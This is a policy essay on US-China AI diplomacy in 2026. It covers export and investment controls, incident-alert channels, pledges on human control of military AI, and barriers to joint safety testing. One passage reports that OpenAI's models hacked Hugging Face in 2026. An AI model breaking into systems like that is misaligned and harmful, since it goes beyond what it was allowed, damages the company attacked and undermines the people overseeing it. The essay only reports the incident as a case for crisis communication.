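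The members had wanted to block military technology and leave other trade alone, but a country's army draws on the same factories and engineers as the rest of its economy. American officials pushed for wider controls whenever the Soviet threat seemed to grow, as it did after the Korean War broke out and after the invasion of Afghanistan. A 1976 report to the US Defense Department recommended controlling the knowledge of how to design and make things rather than the finished products. The department then listed fifteen broad areas of technology. The report also recommended controlling ordinary commercial computers, because using them would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. The Treasury's 2026 proposal, which would cover Chinese makers of office software, is similarly far from the original military concern.

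In 1987 American analysts found that Soviet submarines had surprisingly quiet propellers. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets the milling machines used to make them, a serious breach of CoCom's export rules. That December, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev still signed the treaty scrapping shorter-range missiles.

CoCom's effect is hard to assess. The head of the Pentagon's export control effort estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Soon afterwards, the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of chips. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes the Soviet lag mainly to an economy that could not absorb the technology it obtained, a weakness China does not share.

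### What is different about AI

The American and Soviet economies were barely linked, so Moscow had little to withhold when CoCom widened its restrictions. China can stop rare-earth exports, which gives American officials a reason to bargain over their controls. The officials who do so may be the same ones who talk about AI safety.

Each side could also count the other's missiles. Satellites photographed silos, bombers and submarines, and treaties assigned each type of missile a number of warheads. A finished AI model, by contrast, is a file that fits on a few hard drives. Outsiders can see a large data centre from orbit, but not what its owner is training there.

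The arms talks concerned missiles, while CoCom mostly dealt with machine tools, computers and other manufacturing technology. In AI, the same model can be a commercial product, the target of an export control and the subject of a safety talk. When American officials ask how a Chinese laboratory tests its models, Chinese officials may suspect them of trying to learn about a competitor's product, and American officials may suspect the same when Chinese officials ask.

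### Talks with China before 2026

China has repeatedly broken off talks with the United States, usually over Taiwan. After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited the island in August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in several other areas, including climate change and drug trafficking. That October the United States imposed its chip controls, the broadest technology restriction China had yet faced. In November Xi and President Biden met in Bali and agreed to resume the climate talks. A year later they agreed to resume the military talks. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control, this time over American arms sales to Taiwan.

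Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI in November 2023, four weeks after the United States tightened its chip controls. Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. On the same day, Biden raised tariffs on Chinese chips and electric cars. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office. The tariffs may have discouraged further talks, but the election campaign may have too, and the exchange of complaints in Geneva gave neither side much reason to meet again soon.

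In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people rather than AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two weeks later, the United States imposed new chip controls, which prompted China to ban mineral exports. Neither government withdrew the Lima statement, but neither had to do anything to keep it, since it created no office, inspections or further meetings.

### The boards and the first AI dialogue

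Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by the phrase, with Washington advertising deals and Beijing advertising a doctrine.

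The deals included two new bodies for managing economic disputes, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Board of Trade first met by video on November 13, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of trade council* (2026). It is mainly working on a plan for each country to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods. The cuts cover non-strategic imports, such as farm products and consumer goods, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne.

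The Board of Investment, the natural place to discuss screening, has been much less visible. China's commerce ministry said in September that the two sides had discussed setting it up, but neither government seems to have announced a meeting by early December. Meanwhile, the rules it might have discussed have gone ahead.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that officials held a dedicated AI dialogue in September, during trade consultations in the United States. Fudan University, in Shanghai, had noted after the May summit that diplomats shaped the 2024 AI talks, whereas trade negotiators were now reported to be coordinating the issue. Trade negotiators meet often, so they can discuss AI regularly. Fudan also expected the dialogue to lean towards trade-related matters, including export controls.

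Trump was publicly cool towards this. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on the morning of his summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. In the same week his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

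The summit ended with an agreement to create that channel and to hold another exchange on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, which are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", and promised the exchange "by November", while China's State Council wrote "AI" and "in November". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story. In it, Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, interpreted the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make the stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

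In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its chief executive told the UN Security Council that his team used an open Chinese model in its defence because the safeguards on closed American models had blocked it from using those. If an American model had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Chinese officials would have had to guess whether it was an accident or an attack. An AI alert, such as a prompt call from Washington, could have helped them decide. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, urge the two governments to get into the habit of talking before they need to.

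But the channel is still mostly a promise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account with ties to Chinese state television, partly explains why. It cites a person involved on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two governments planned to discuss specifics in November. The article suggests that officials first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then on which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if a government doesn't report.

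### What happened in November

Both governments moved to tighten their rules in October, before that meeting was due, China through its draft AI export controls and the US Treasury through its investment proposal.

Talk of cooperation continued anyway. On November 10, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the American remote-access rule for chips, and officials from both countries discussed farm trade in Beijing the following week, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first agricultural working group meeting under Board of Trade* (2026).

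The Shenzhen meeting produced little that anyone could check. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the financial news site BigGo Finance, reported that the leaders had agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but did not list them. Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence, but he did not say what either of them meant by it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that, on the day of the meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for safety cooperation.

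Bessent gave more detail a day later, which may be what the phrase referred to. He told CNBC that the two leaders agreed people should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that picked its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first promise but might not break the second. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The Lima statement was narrower but clearer, since most people know what launching a nuclear weapon means.

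It is unclear whether the separate AI dialogue took place. On November 24, the caption to a column by Abiri in Caixin, a Chinese magazine, still described it as set for November, but no public report of a session had appeared by December 5. The governments may have delayed it, or counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the dialogue. They may also have met without announcing it, since the commerce ministry disclosed the September dialogue only afterwards, at a routine press conference. If they did meet, they announced no thresholds, deadlines or contact points.

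| Restriction | Nearest talks | What became of the talks |
|---|---|---|
| US chip controls (October 2022) | Climate talks, which China had suspended over Taiwan | Leaders agreed to resume them in November |
| Tighter US chip controls (October 2023) | Proposed AI talks | Leaders agreed to hold them four weeks later |
| US tariffs on Chinese chips and cars (May 14, 2024) | AI talks in Geneva | Held the same day, with no second round |
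| Wider US chip controls (December 2024) | Lima statement on nuclear weapons, two weeks earlier | Neither side withdrew it |
| US investment proposal (October 22, 2026) | AI dialogue due in November | No report of a separate session by December 5 |
| US remote-access rule (November 16, 2026) | Shenzhen summit | Went ahead three days later |

No restriction in the table clearly ended a channel, whereas disputes over Taiwan ended several. Talks between leaders and trade talks both continued in the autumn of 2026, but technical work on AI, where the two governments would have to settle details, seems to have declined. That decline may have nothing to do with the restrictions, because even allies would find two months a short time to define a "serious incident".

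The table may make talks look more resilient to restrictions than they are, because it leaves out any restrictions that officials held back to protect a summit. In 2026, both governments also wanted to keep the trade truce, which gave them a reason to continue meeting regardless of their views on AI.

In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI even as it prepared for talks. A government that expects a new restriction has less reason to walk out of talks when it comes.

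### Safety work that the rules allow, and work they could stop

Investment screening applies to ownership, so it doesn't affect the simplest safety work, such as an official calling Beijing about a runaway model or a researcher publishing a test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon. Joint work is more exposed to restrictions if it requires moving people or copies of models between the countries or setting up a shared company.

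| Safety work | What it needs | Rules that could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | A contact on each side and an agreed threshold | No investment rule; secrecy laws may limit the details |
| Swapping published tests | Nothing beyond publication | None of the investment rules |
| Testing a rival's model online | An account with the developer | No investment rule; the developer may refuse access |
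| Handing over a copy of a model for testing | A transfer of the model itself | China's draft AI export controls |
| Sending experts to train foreign testers | Travel and teaching | China's outbound rules on technical staff and training |
| A joint testing company | Shared ownership and money | The US outbound rules, China's outbound security review, and CFIUS if it is in the United States |

Testing a model online can look like theft. A tester might send a model many thousands of questions and store the answers, which is also how a developer distils a rival's model. Without prior agreement, an American company that spotted the traffic would probably cut the tester off. To prevent this, the two governments would have to name the testers in advance and limit what they could do with the answers.

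The joint company faces the most serious problem. Suppose an American non-profit and a Beijing university each put $2 million into a jointly owned laboratory in Beijing that checks models for dangerous abilities. To do this at scale, the laboratory trains a small model to grade the answers of larger ones, which means it is developing an AI system. Under Part 850, the small model would probably fall below the computing thresholds. The Treasury's proposal drops those thresholds, so the American investment could become illegal unless an exception applied. If the partners instead signed a contract for the same work and owned nothing jointly, the investment rules would not normally apply, though export controls might.

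The rules push cooperation towards calls, papers and contracts. This may matter little at first, because the two governments have not yet managed to hold the calls. It would matter more if they later wanted permanent teams to inspect each other's models, since those teams would need staff, equipment and perhaps copies of the models.

Safety methods can also help a competitor. Developers can use a test that finds where a model fails to decide what to fix, and a more reliable model sells better and is more useful to an army. Officials who want to share testing methods therefore need to decide which ones they would be content for a rival's best laboratory to use. Tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons are a good candidate, since neither country gains if the other's models help a terrorist. But an exact list of the questions that draw out dangerous answers would also be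 useful to terrorists.

### Terms for a bargain

The CSIS researchers' proposal for limits on export controls could also cover investment. A bargain that left room for safety work might have four terms, each requiring concessions from both governments.

Each government would publish a narrow scope for its restrictions and leave everything outside it alone. The United States would return to something like Part 850. China would define "key technologies" and say when a company that has moved abroad stops counting as Chinese. Computing thresholds go out of date, but officials could review them on a fixed date each year so that the rival would not mistake a routine adjustment for a provocation.

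They would also give notice before imposing new controls. The Treasury already does this for investment by publishing drafts and taking comments, but the remote-access rule took effect three days after its release. Long notice lets buyers stockpile chips. Officials can prevent a similar rush in investment more easily, by applying the final rule to any deal signed after the notice. For chips, a call to Beijing the day before the announcement would give buyers no time to stockpile and still let Washington explain that a rule had been planned earlier. Such a call might have helped in May 2025, when a warning about Huawei's chips came one day after a truce.

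The governments would agree on standards for putting companies on lists and taking them off. At present a committee of American departments can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a company can easily stay listed after the reason for listing it has gone. There is a small precedent for a better arrangement in August 2023, when the Commerce Department took 27 Chinese organisations off a milder list, of companies whose honesty it could not confirm, after completing checks on them. A standard of this kind would give companies a reason to allow checks, though it would do little for a company that really does supply the Chinese army.

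The last term is an exemption for safety work. This is an unusually good time to add one because neither the Treasury's new investment rule nor China's AI export controls are final, so either government could do it without undoing a rule already in force. The exemption could cover incident response, testing for named dangers, and training testers. Any project that claimed it would have to register with both governments, share its results with both, and pay its investors no profit. Officials could still exclude advanced chips and complete copies of the most powerful models from the exemption.

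Incident alerts also need a promise from each government not to use the other's reports as grounds for new restrictions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hiding an incident fails half the time and does the government 10 units of harm when it fails, or 5 on average. If reporting does only 3 units of harm, through embarrassment, the government reports. If the rival answers reports with new controls, the harm from reporting might rise to 6, and the government keeps quiet. Both governments would be tempted to break the promise. An American politician who wanted tighter chip rules could cite a Chinese admission that a model had escaped control, and an American admission would be just as useful to politicians in Beijing.

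### Talks as cover, and controls as currency

Critics of safety talks suspect that one side uses them for other purposes. Roytburg observes that the summit let Beijing present itself as the responsible party on AI, while Trump could claim that China shared his hands-off approach. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Pakistan, a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

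If talks were effective cover, they should have delayed restrictions, but in the autumn of 2026 they did not. The investment proposal and the chip rule both came out in the four weeks before the Shenzhen summit. The administration did hold back other measures, such as sanctions for cyberespionage, but it did so to protect the trade truce. There is little sign that AI safety talks alone have delayed restrictions on either side.

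The worry that Washington will trade its controls away is better founded. Loosening the chip controls was among Xi's top requests in September, and the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, which exist for bargaining. An American negotiator who badly wanted a safety agreement might offer to loosen them in return. Moving the dialogue to diplomats or scientists would reduce the temptation, but the diplomats' talks of 2024 ended after one meeting, while trade officials keep meeting. A workable compromise might be to hold the AI talks on the trade officials' schedule but give them their own delegation, with no power over tariffs or licences.

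Access to American chips may also be losing value as a bargaining tool. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it can buy with a licence, because it was building its own supply. Slow licensing may be part of the reason, and Bessent had an interest in playing down what the controls cost American companies. But if he is right, Washington would get less for easing the chip rules than it might have two years earlier, and safety talks would depend more on whether both governments fear the same accidents.

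### Promises that nobody can check

Some of the promises made so far cannot be verified. Satellites cannot show whether an officer approved a strike or only watched a machine carry it out, so the pledge on military AI rests on trust, and a government that broke it in wartime would probably deny it. Testing the software hardly helps, because a later update can remove the need for human approval.

Other promises need less verification. When one government sends the other a testing method, the other can run it and see whether it works. Incident alerts are useful even if each side reports only some of its incidents, and an incident that crosses the border will come to light anyway. A government loses little if its rival cheats on either kind of cooperation, so both can start before anyone has solved verification.

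Limits on how powerful a model a country may train would need verification, because a hidden breach could bring a large advantage. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed to the Security Council that governments begin with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify each other's commitments. Cold War arms control followed roughly that order. The missile limits of 1972 relied on satellites and a promise not to interfere with them, and American inspectors did not enter Soviet missile bases under a treaty until 1988. Inspectors under an AI agreement would have to see inside private companies' data centres, some of them in third countries, and today's restrictions give those companies good reason to keep a rival's experts out.
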